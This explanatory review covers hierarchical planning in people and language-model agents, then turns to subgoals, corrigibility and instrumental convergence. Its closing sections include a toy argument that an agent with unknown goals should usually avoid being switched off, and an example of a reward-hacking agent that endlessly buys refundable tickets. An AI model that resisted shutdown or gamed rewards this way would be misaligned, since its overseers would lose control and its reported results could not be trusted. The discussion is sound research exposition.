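Members of the same group had tested the idea of saving effort more directly in 2023. They proposed that people divide tasks to reduce planning effort while still doing the task well. They asked 806 people about the subgoals they would use to travel through 30 small networks of places. This account fitted the answers better than two rival accounts did. The best single predictor of people's choices was how many of the shortest routes pass through a place, a common measure of a bottleneck. Saving planning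 effort would therefore explain why bottlenecks make good subgoals.

This account can also justify a plan that looks like a mistake. From S, leaving the room by the nearest door, B, takes four more moves than the best route. If comparing the two doors would take more effort than making four extra moves, the agent is right to leave through B. A recursively optimal policy may then be a sensible choice for an agent with limited time.

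Kryven, Curtis and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive maps are generative programs* that people do something similar. They asked 30 people to find a hidden exit in mazes built from repeated units, and analysed 20 of the mazes. The exit could be in any hidden cell, and a cell became visible once nothing blocked the player's view of it. The path with the fewest expected steps often cut across the units, but people mostly searched one unit at a time, then moved to the nearest unsearched one.

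Kryven and colleagues think people represent such a maze as a short program, roughly "this unit, then the same unit rotated, then the same again". In their model, a language model writes programs that rebuild the map from repeated pieces. Their model favours short, accurate programs, then plans a search of each kind of piece once and reuses it wherever that piece appears. The resulting plan is the best possible within each piece but not over the whole maze. Their model predicted people's choices better than either an ideal planner or one that gave less weight to distant outcomes.

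The results are good evidence that people divide a maze into units. They are weaker evidence that people reuse a stored plan, because someone who made a new plan for each room would also search room by room. The researchers also expected people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning to search more by units. This pattern appeared in pilot studies but was not significant in the main experiment.

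### Could a routine do without a hierarchy?

In all these accounts, the agent stores its high-level actions as separate units. Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut challenged this in 2004 with a model of someone making coffee or tea. They used a *recurrent* neural network, in which each internal state affects the next. At each step, the network received a description of the object in view and the object in hand, and produced an action, such as picking up a spoon. They trained it on correct sequences for both drinks.

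No part of the network represented "add sugar" or the goal of having a sweet drink, but it still produced both sequences correctly, including the steps they share. When Botvinick and Plaut slightly disturbed its internal state, it made mistakes like those of absent-minded people, such as leaving out a stage. When they disturbed it more, its behaviour became disorganised, like that of some patients with brain damage.

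They also saw an advantage in having no separate units. Someone may take one spoonful of sugar in tea and two in coffee, so adding sugar is a slightly different action for each drink. A network can store two similar patterns, one for each drink, whereas a system with a single "add sugar" procedure needs an extra instruction specifying the drink.

Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice replied in 2006. They had their own model of routine action, in which explicit procedures are arranged in a hierarchy and compete for control. They used further arguments and simulations to show that people need explicit procedures and goals to behave as flexibly as they do. For example, someone who finds the sugar bowl empty can use a packet of sugar instead, because both serve the same goal. A network that doesn't represent that goal has no general basis for treating the two as interchangeable, and may have to learn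 each substitution from examples.

Botvinick and Plaut's network shows that behaviour can divide neatly into parts without the agent having a separate unit for each part, much as Pengi played its game without a plan. This argument is strong for habits but less convincing for new problems, such as the puzzles in the Lightbot studies, which participants had never seen before. Those participants also wrote out subroutines explicitly, but the game invited them to, so those studies don't establish what people store when they simply act. A reasonable view is that people need explicit subgoals mainly to work out an unfamiliar task or repair a routine that has gone wrong, and can do without them when a well-practised routine goes smoothly.

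### Agents that write their own abstractions

An agent can store a high-level action explicitly as a sequence of steps, but the sequence may fail when circumstances change. *Learning a Hierarchical Planner from Humans in Multiple Generations* (Hernandez Cano, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that avoids this by storing goals together with ways of dividing them into subgoals. In the paper's example, a person in one kitchen teaches a cooking robot that a taco is salsa and meat. The robot already knows how to make salsa with tomato and red pepper. In a second kitchen, which has neither ingredient, someone teaches it to use avocado and green pepper. In a third kitchen, the robot can combine the taco from the first with the salsa from the second, because the taco recipe includes salsa as a goal, which the robot can achieve in more than one way.

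In simulations and an experiment with 360 people, this system adapted faster and solved more complex tasks than systems that stored fixed programs. But people still supplied its goals and gave it hints about how to divide them.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, give much of that work to a language model. Their agent, TheoryCoder-2, plays simple computer games on a grid. It works as follows:

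1. The language model reads a description of the starting state and writes a set of high-level actions, each with preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS.
2. It writes short programs that check whether a high-level fact, such as "the door is unlocked", is true in a given state of the game.
3. The agent tries some random moves, and the language model writes a program that predicts what each move does.
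4. An ordinary planner finds a sequence of high-level actions that reaches the goal.
5. For each high-level action, a second search uses the prediction program to find moves that bring about its effects.
6. If the game doesn't go as predicted, the language model corrects the prediction program, and the agent plans again.

The agent keeps what it has written and tries to reuse it in later games. In one series, it learned to pick up a key, then to unlock a door, and then faced three levels that needed both skills. The next table shows how many *tokens* (words or parts of words) the language model had to process. The third column gives the count when the agent had to start from nothing in each game, and the last gives the count for a reasoning model that planned the moves directly.

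| Task | TheoryCoder-2 | Nothing kept | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a key | 8,588 | 8,588 | 2,405 |
| Unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 5,705 |
| First combined level | 1,961 | 44,725 | 40,960 |
| Second combined level | 2,528 | 45,175 | 49,973 |
| Third combined level | 2,454 | 45,017 | 29,791 |
| All 13 tasks in the study | 121,529 | 268,241 | 157,206 |

Learning the two skills took far more tokens than just solving the first two games, but by the end of the first combined level the agent had saved enough tokens to make up the difference. It was also the only design to solve both the first and third combined levels. Keeping its abstractions reduced the number of tokens the agent needed but didn't make it more capable, since it could still solve the tasks when it started without them.

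TheoryCoder-2 can also combine several steps into one action. In a dungeon game, it wrote a single "attack" action that covered picking up a wand, aiming it at a monster and firing it.

The comparison with a reasoning model is dated because it used o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. A newer model might solve the combined levels directly with much less effort. The comparison between keeping the abstractions and starting from scratch is more informative because both sides used the same language model.

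It is also doubtful how far the agent *discovered* its high-level actions. The language model wrote them from the starting state alone, before the agent had made a move. Its training text presumably included a lot about keys and doors, so it could draw on high-level actions that people had already described. Ahmed and colleagues also gave it simple examples, such as an "eat" action that changes something from not eaten to eaten, and they call these crucial for getting actions that are neither too detailed nor too vague. They also arranged the games in order of difficulty.

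The language model also made mistakes when linking the high-level facts to the details of the game. When the game described doors as either "open_door" or "closed_door", it wrote a program that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the description. The problem went away when the researchers described each door as one object that could be closed or locked. Ahmed and colleagues expect that in less familiar environments, an agent will need to learn its high-level actions by trial and error.

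## How well do language-model agents plan long tasks?

A language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that converts its text into actions, such as mouse clicks or database queries, and passes back the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls this software the *harness*. Harnesses differ in how much planning they require from the model before it acts.

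- In *plan-then-execute* designs, the model first writes a complete plan. For the trip, it would list the train, the ticket, the bus and the address, and then carry out the list.
- In *step-by-step* designs, the model chooses one action, sees the result and chooses the next. It would buy the ticket and only then consider what to do about the bus.
- In *subgoal* designs, the model sets itself a subgoal such as having a ticket, works towards it step by step, and plans again when it has reached the subgoal or failed.

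Some systems add a search, in which the model writes several possible continuations and compares them. In others, the model only translates the problem into a formal description, and a conventional planner finds the plan.

Chen and colleagues think the right design depends on how uncertain the environment is. A full plan works if the world will still match it when the agent reaches the later steps, but in a less predictable world the agent should decide as it goes. They say no one has tested this cleanly yet.

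### Full plans or single steps?

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) tests the two simplest designs on questions that an agent answers by querying databases or searching documents. One question is whether Google has more employees than the company that owns Instagram. A full plan for it has four steps: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare employee numbers.

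The researchers compared two designs, one in which the model wrote the whole plan at the start and replanned only if a step failed, and another in which it chose one step at a time. They tested both with four models on five sets of questions. In 17 of the 20 comparisons, accuracy differed by less than four percentage points. The table shows one of these 17, followed by the largest difference in each direction.

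| Model and questions | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Full plans used fewer input tokens in every comparison, often by a factor of two or three. Before every step, a step-by-step harness has to send the model all its tool descriptions and the growing record of what has happened. Three of the four models produced more output tokens when they made full plans, but the input was so much larger than the output that the total still fell.

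Gemini-3-Flash did badly when it planned only one step at a time, partly because it repeated itself. On the HotpotQA questions, it made exactly the same call more than once in 45.5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% when it used full plans. In one case it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and ran the same search again. With a full plan, it turned to the other director in the question and came back to Schlesinger later with a more specific search. Otani and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to change its approach when it has to rewrite the whole remaining plan than when it only has to produce the next step.

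An agent that replans only after a failure resembles the bold agents in Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, which did well when the world changed slowly. The databases here didn't change while the agent was working, and failures were easy to detect because the tool returned nothing useful. An agent that waits for an error message would miss a mistake that doesn't produce one, such as boarding the wrong train. The results are good evidence for full plans in stable settings with obvious failures, but Otani and colleagues accept that deciding step by step may still be better when the agent has to explore.

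### Learning when to change subgoal

The subgoal design lies between these two, but it needs some way of deciding when a subgoal is finished or no longer worth pursuing. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained language models to make this decision themselves. At every turn, the model writes three things:

1. KEEP or SWITCH, which says whether it will continue with its present subgoal.
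2. The subgoal, in ordinary words. If the model wrote KEEP, it copies the old one.
3. One action.

Suppose the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet. The model might start with the subgoal of finding a cup, keep that subgoal while it searches the kitchen, and switch to cleaning once it is holding a cup. Such a subgoal works much like an option in reinforcement learning, except that the model can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list.

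Training is the hard part because the agent may receive a reward only at the end of the task. If it fails after thirty actions, the cause could be one of the actions, a badly chosen subgoal, or switching subgoals too early. HiPER therefore learns two estimates. V_high(s) is the reward the agent can expect from state s if it chooses a new subgoal there, and V_low(s, o) is the reward it can expect if it continues with subgoal o. Training uses these estimates to judge each kind of decision separately.

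| Decision | What the training compares |
|---|---|
| An action | How things turned out after it, and what the agent could expect under its current subgoal |
| A subgoal | The agent's prospects when the subgoal ended, plus any reward on the way, and its prospects when it chose the subgoal |
| Keep or switch | The value of choosing a new subgoal and the value of keeping the old one |

For the last of these, the training signal is:

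signal = (q − β) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

Here q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability the model gave to switching. Suppose the agent would succeed 80% of the time with a new subgoal and 60% of the time with the old one, and the only reward is 1 for success. If β was 0.3 and the model switched, the signal is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which makes switching more likely next time. If the model kept the old subgoal, the signal is −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06, which makes keeping it less likely.

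Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used two small models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Training method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method | 68.2 | 82.8 | 51.5 | 68.7 |
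| GiGPO, the best earlier method | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HiPER | 95.3 | 97.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 |

With the larger model, the biggest gain over GiGPO on household tasks was in finding and placing two objects, where success rose from 79.2% to 95.5%. One would expect subgoals to help most on this kind of task.

Some of the improvement comes from making the model write down its subgoal. When the researchers trained the smaller model with GiGPO but used HiPER's output format, it completed 91.1% of the household tasks. The format therefore accounts for 4.4 of the 8.6 points that HiPER gained over GiGPO, and HiPER's way of learning accounts for the other 4.2. The second figure is uncertain because it is based on three training runs per method, and GiGPO's results with this format varied by several points between runs. The format reduced the untrained model's success rate from 8.3% to 2.9%.

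Early in training, the agent switched subgoals often, but it later learned to stay with one for several steps. Nobody gave it examples of good subgoals or rewarded it for staying with one, so it seems to have learned to do so from the rewards for finishing tasks. Both settings are simulations, however, and the agents trained on the same kinds of task they faced in the tests.

### Is the plan at fault, or its execution?

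An agent can fail because its plan was bad or because it carried out a good plan badly, and a single success rate doesn't distinguish the two. Aghzal, Stein and Yao scored planning and execution separately in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the shop branch nearest a given postcode and setting it as the user's home store.

The researchers' agent first listed subgoals, then tried to achieve each one through actions such as clicking and typing. If it got stuck, it could replan once. They also gave it plans based on the steps that human experts had marked as essential, to test how well it carried out a plan that was already good.

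GPT-5 nano did poorly with human plans, completing every subgoal in only 38.5% of cases and succeeding at 36.4% of the tasks. The plans it wrote itself were not bad. It wrote some in ordinary language and some in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard format that, like STRIPS, gives each step preconditions and effects.

| | Human plan | Model's plan, ordinary language | Model's plan, PDDL |
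|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per plan | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Actions per task | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps that the plan left out | | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Steps that match nothing in the human plan | | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model seldom left out anything important, but it added unnecessary steps, though fewer when it planned in the formal language PDDL. The agent did only slightly worse when carrying out the PDDL plans than the human ones.

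Most of the problems came from individual actions. About a third of them changed nothing on the page. When the agent went straight to a web address, the page didn't exist 32% of the time. When it had to name both an action and the part of the page to use it on, 34% of its actions were invalid. Letting it pick from a numbered list of possible actions cut this to 2%, but it tended to pick arbitrarily when it was unsure.

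If failures are independent, an agent that achieves each subgoal 73% of the time will complete all three subgoals of a typical human plan only 39% of the time.

Aghzal and colleagues count only the subgoals as the plan, but what they count as execution also involves means-end reasoning on a small scale. A human plan had about three subgoals and the agent took about seven actions, so the agent had to work out two or three actions for each subgoal. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that these agents can plan but not act. The agent seems to lack knowledge of what its actions will do on the website in front of it. The results of replanning support this reading. After one round, the agent completed more subgoals and more tasks, although its new plans resembled the human ones less. By then it had seen some of the website and could write a plan that suited the site.

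The main limitation is the choice of models. GPT-5 nano is a small, cheap model, and the other two, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse, with success rates of 29.2% and 17.3% on the human plans. Larger models may well have a different balance of strengths. The researchers also used GPT-5 nano to judge whether the agents had succeeded, though they checked some of its judgements by hand. With only 104 tasks, the 36.4% could easily be off by nine points in either direction.

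### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi separates planning from execution more clearly, because its solution is very long but easy to describe. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked language models to solve it by listing every move. They focused mainly on models that write out their reasoning before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

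Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle almost every time with five discs, which takes 31 moves. With eight discs, which takes 255, its reasoning almost never contained a correct solution. The other models' accuracy also collapsed as the number of discs grew. As they neared the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of discs. Following a method should be much easier than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models have a limited ability to carry out logical steps.

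*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the test measured how much the models could write out rather than whether they could solve the puzzle. In its preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models were asked instead for a short program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. They did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

The limit on output explains only some of Apple's results. The models could write up to 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a list for 13 discs needs roughly 82,000 and doesn't fit, but a list for eight discs needs only about 2,550. In one of Apple's tests with 12 discs, Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves, long before it could have reached the limit. Even so, the comment is right that a model can fail to list the moves even when it has a correct method for finding them.

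*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raises the separate problem that some starting positions in Apple's tests had no solution. This matters for the overall results but not for the Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved with any number of discs.

The table compares these two results with Meyerson and colleagues' twenty-disc solution.

| Study | Where the method came from | Who carried it out | Result |
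|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | The model, or the prompt | The model, in one long answer | Near-zero accuracy once there were enough discs |
| *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* | The model | A computer running the model's program | Very high accuracy with 15 discs |
| Meyerson and colleagues | The prompt | The model, one move at a time, with voting | No errors in 1,048,575 moves |

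These results suggest that the models of 2025 had learned how to solve the puzzle but couldn't reliably carry out the solution in a single answer. Dividing the work into single moves, or leaving it to a computer, removed the difficulty. Putting the method in the prompt presumably didn't help because the models had already learned it.

None of the three is good evidence that a model could *find* such a plan. The puzzle is over a century old and its solution is in many textbooks, so a model that writes the program may be remembering it. In a more informative puzzle from Apple, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The solution for three pairs has only 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to find it and typically broke a rule after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web.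 If so, these models' success depended more on whether they had seen similar plans before than on the length of the plan.

These models are now well out of date, and current ones are unlikely to fail at exactly the same points. Many agents can also run the programs they write, so they don't need to list thousands of moves one by one.

### Plans inside the model

The plans discussed so far are ones that a model writes down. A model could also plan internally, by settling on something to write later before it writes the words that lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found an example when they traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets.

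The first line of one couplet ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity that represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they added activity for "green", it wrote one ending in "green". The model had therefore chosen its last word in advance, as a kind of goal, and picked the earlier words to lead up to it.

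This is strong evidence because the researchers changed the plan and the writing changed with it. But the plan reached only to the end of one line, so the result doesn't show that a model can hold a plan internally for an afternoon's work. Evidence from longer tasks points towards planning in text. In Apple's puzzles of medium difficulty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote out several wrong solutions before the right one, so at least part of its search was in the text it wrote. HiPER's agent copies its subgoal at every turn. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude from recent work that whether an agent's plan lasts through a long task depends on how the harness manages the text the model can see. If the harness deletes the plan to save space, the agent may well lose it.

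### How long a task can they complete?

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the *time horizon*, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve passes through 50%, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

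This measures how long a task takes a person, not how many steps a model plans ahead or how long the model works. A programmer may take an hour to find a single wrong character, which can then be corrected in one step. A model may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
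| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026). METR later made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, March 2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026), which warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. The measure can therefore show that the best models have passed about 16 hours, but not by how much.

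These figures are compatible with web agents failing at most tasks of seven actions, because METR's highest values are for much larger models and programming suits agents unusually well. Agents can run a program to see whether it works. A long time horizon doesn't show which part of the work improved, since a model could raise its score by planning better, making fewer mistakes, noticing more of them or knowing more about software.

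The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of how success falls with length in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. This is the same idea as a constant error rate per step. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then:

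chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of its 50% horizon. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR estimated it at 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% horizon. Claude was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict.

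Ord's idea may still be right for some tasks. He assumes that tasks differ only in length, but some short tasks may require something that a language model can't do. Suppose Claude always failed 16% of tasks, however short, and had a constant failure rate on the rest. The next table compares this with a constant rate on all tasks.

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | The same, but 16% of tasks are impossible |
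|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 75% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 15% |

The last column reproduces both of METR's figures, but many other explanations would too, since two numbers can't determine the shape of a whole curve, and METR took both from a fitted curve. Which explanation is right affects how to make an agent more reliable. If errors build up over time, it helps to check the work more often or divide it into shorter parts. If the agent can't do some tasks at all, shorter parts will help only if they isolate the step it can't do, so that a person or another tool can take over that step.

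## Can a subgoal come to be pursued for its own sake?

An agent that divides a long task into parts spends most of its time working towards subgoals rather than the end. Ideally, a subgoal's only value comes from the end it serves. The traveller wants a train ticket because it wants to be at the Friday meeting, so it should stop wanting the ticket if it gets to the venue some other way, loses interest in the meeting or finds a better way to travel.

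In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) calls the value of an end *terminal* and the derived value of a means *instrumental*. In his example, someone puts their car keys in their pocket so they can drive to the supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, they take the keys out again and order a chocolate pizza by phone.

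Yudkowsky's ideal decision-maker doesn't need instrumental values, because it picks the action with the highest expected value. In his example, a sister has pneumonia, and her survival is worth 1 and her death 0. If she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, giving her penicillin has an expected value of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The calculation includes no value for her having penicillin in her body.

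Agents use instrumental values to plan efficiently. If a state usually leads to the end, however the agent reached it, the agent can aim for that state without working out everything that follows. This shortcut sometimes fails because the way the agent reaches the state matters. Someone who needs to get into their car to drive to the shop wouldn't tear off the door with a steam shovel. Instrumental values also depend on beliefs. If Yudkowsky came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would keep it away from his sister, though he would want her to live just as much.

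### Counting the same value twice

It makes no sense to add the value of the means to the value of the end, because the total may count the same value more than once (Arbital, *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*).

Suppose that being at the meeting on time is worth 60, and that to get there the traveller must have a ticket, be on the platform and reach the city. If any of these were missing, the traveller would lose the whole 60, so each has an instrumental value of 60. Adding these to the value of the meeting gives 240, but the trip is still worth only 60. An agent that used such totals would also prefer needlessly long routes, because having to change trains at a junction would add another necessary state and raise the total to 300.

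### A goal with its reason attached

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analyse intention by specifying when an agent can drop its goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly revised version of the central definition. An agent has a *persistent goal* p relative to a condition q if:

- it believes that p is false;
- it wants p to be true at some point;
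- it will keep wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

The condition q is the agent's reason for keeping the goal. For a subgoal, q is usually that the agent has some further goal. Without such a condition, the agent would keep the goal as stubbornly as Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent.

In the trip, p is "I have a ticket" and q is "I have the goal of going by train". The traveller holds the goal of going by train relative to its goal of being at the meeting.

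| What the traveller learns | What happens to the goal of having a ticket |
|---|---|
| Its payment has gone through | The traveller has achieved it |
| The train has sold out | The traveller must drop it, because its goals have to be consistent with its beliefs |
| The organisers have cancelled the meeting | The traveller can drop the train, and then the ticket |
| A colleague is offering a better lift | The traveller must keep it |

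The mistake in the last row is in the traveller's reasons, not in the definition. The traveller still wants to be at the meeting after being offered the lift, so its reason for going by train still holds. To be free to accept the lift, it should hold the goal of going by train relative to a stronger condition, such as "I want to be at the meeting, and the train is the best way I know of getting there".

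The definition also specifies how long an agent must keep a goal, but doesn't require the agent to drop the goal when q becomes false. A traveller who still wanted a ticket after the organisers cancelled the meeting would satisfy the definition. An ideal agent also needs a rule to drop a subgoal when its reason fails and no other reason supports it.

### How a subgoal outlives its reason

Yudkowsky observes that people rarely lose track of plans they made themselves. They are more likely to pursue a pointless subgoal if they never knew the goal it was meant to serve, or no longer think about that goal.

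Suppose the traveller asks an assistant to buy a ticket but doesn't mention the meeting. If the assistant hears that the meeting is off, they will buy the ticket anyway, because as far as they know the traveller still wants it. Explaining the purpose would help, but only if the assistant also finds out when it no longer applies.

Levesque and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If each has only an individual intention, the second driver could recognise the road and pull over to enjoy the scenery, leaving the first to wonder what had happened. In their account of joint commitment, someone who privately discovers that the shared goal is achieved or impossible must try to make sure that both people know it. If the traveller and the assistant were jointly committed to the trip, the traveller would have to tell the assistant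 about the cancellation.

Habits can cause the same trouble within one person. Someone who used to queue for tickets may still arrive at the station forty minutes early, although they now book online. They still value arriving early as a means, without checking whether it still leads to anything.

Training can separate a subgoal from its end more thoroughly. A part of an agent that earns rewards only for its own subtask can't account for the rest of the task, which is why a recursively optimal policy may leave a room by the wrong door for the overall task. Designers can also mix means and ends by rewarding the whole agent for both. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to very poor results by the designer's real standard.

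An agent could come to pursue a subgoal for its own sake if its designer rewards the subgoal directly. Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 60 for reaching a venue, which ends the task, and a reward of 1 for each ticket it buys, because tickets help it get there. The agent can return tickets for a full refund, so it can keep buying them. If there is no deadline and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, buying one more ticket before leaving always adds 1 to the total, so the agent never leaves. The same would happen if the reward for each ticket were only 0.01.

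An agent can also learn to value a means when the designer rewards only the end. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In training, an agent that wanted keys for their own sake could presumably do about as well as one that wanted them only to open chests.

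### Is there a difference in kind?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He compares it to dividing genes into terminal ones, which evolution passes on for their own sake, and instrumental ones, which help it pass on the terminal ones. Chlorophyll genes seldom change, so someone who treated them as terminal would correctly predict that a plant's other genes evolve in ways that help pass them on. But evolution doesn't preserve chlorophyll genes for their own sake. They evolved early, and so many other genes now depend on them that they are hard to replace.

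Ngo thinks human goals develop in a similar way. People start with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. Those strategies become entrenched as goals, which require strategies of their own. He would describe the resulting goals in terms of which have power over others and which are easiest to replace, without assuming that some are terminal by nature.

Ngo's account describes some people well. Someone may become a lawyer for the money, come to care about the law, and later turn down better-paid work outside it. But other people do a job for thirty years without coming to care about it, so the account also needs to explain why only some subgoals come to be pursued for their own sake.

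Eating spinach for health still differs clearly from eating chocolate for pleasure. If the spinach-eater learns that spinach isn't healthy, they lose their reason to eat it, whereas someone who learns that chocolate is unhealthy may want it just as much. Ngo can say that health has power over the goal of eating spinach but not over the goal of eating chocolate. But a goal that no other goal has power over is roughly what people mean by a terminal goal, so his account makes the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals a matter of degree rather than removing it.

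Ngo also welcomes the process, because it can produce richer goals than the ones a person started with. Judged by the original goals, though, it looks more like a drawback. The lawyer would have earned more if they could have worked just as hard without coming to care about the law.

### Are subgoals friendlier than ends?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, argue that instrumental goals differ in kind from terminal goals, and that this difference could make AI systems safer. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done, but would mind very much if it melted while they were still out getting cocoa powder. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore comes with the constraint of leaving the rest of the plan intact.

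A partial-order planner applies constraints of this kind when it protects its causal links. Wentworth and Lorell extend the idea to plans that nobody has made yet. Suppose a chef's only end is the long-term success of a restaurant, and a customer orders a cake. Not knowing what later customers will order, the chef avoids wasting ingredients and puts the eggs back where the other chefs will find them. Nearly every dish requires clean plates and counter space, so the chef also leaves those available and perhaps wipes down a counter, whereas a chef who cared only about this cake might grab as much of both as possible.

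Wentworth and Lorell then suggest building an AI system with no terminal goals. It would avoid interfering with subgoals that are useful for most ends, and would make its own actions easy to predict. They hope this would make it *corrigible*, a term that *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* uses for AI systems that reliably cooperate with their programmers instead of hindering them.

Max Harms, who posts as Raelifin, objects that the chefs cooperate because they share an end. He argues that two agents that know they have the same end would want to coordinate whether or not their goals are instrumental. He also predicts that an agent with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. Wentworth and Lorell answer that it would do this only in ways that didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave the batteries and robots available for others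 to use.

That answer depends on whose plans the agent takes into account. Other commenters on the post point out that a chef's constraints do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches, and that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which would stop the other chefs from cooking. Conflict is an even harder case, because an agent has a reason to interfere with an enemy's plans.

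Harms's objection seems right. A burglar who needs a ladder will take care not to break it or wake the owners, but only because doing either would spoil the burglary. A subgoal's constraints protect the plan it belongs to, and they protect other people only if that plan takes those people's interests into account.

### Why many ends lead to the same means

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made the best-known early cases for it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) lists the usual candidates, including staying alive, gathering resources and information, keeping options open and protecting one's final goals from change. He suggests that many or all of them are forms of power.

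A simple calculation shows the idea behind the formal results. Suppose the world can end up in ten ways. If an agent lets someone switch it off, it will get the first, and if it stays on, it can choose among the other nine. If we know nothing about its goals and treat all ten outcomes alike, there is a 90% chance that the one it likes best is among the nine. It should therefore usually stay on. (The figure depends on how we divide up the outcomes.)

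In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved results along these lines for Markov decision processes. Tarsney objects that such theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. He instead uses decision trees in which the agent can have any preferences among final outcomes, though he still assumes it maximises expected utility. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. For example, one job might offer more money and another more free time. This convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of an agent that could gain almost absolute power, since such power would help with nearly any end.

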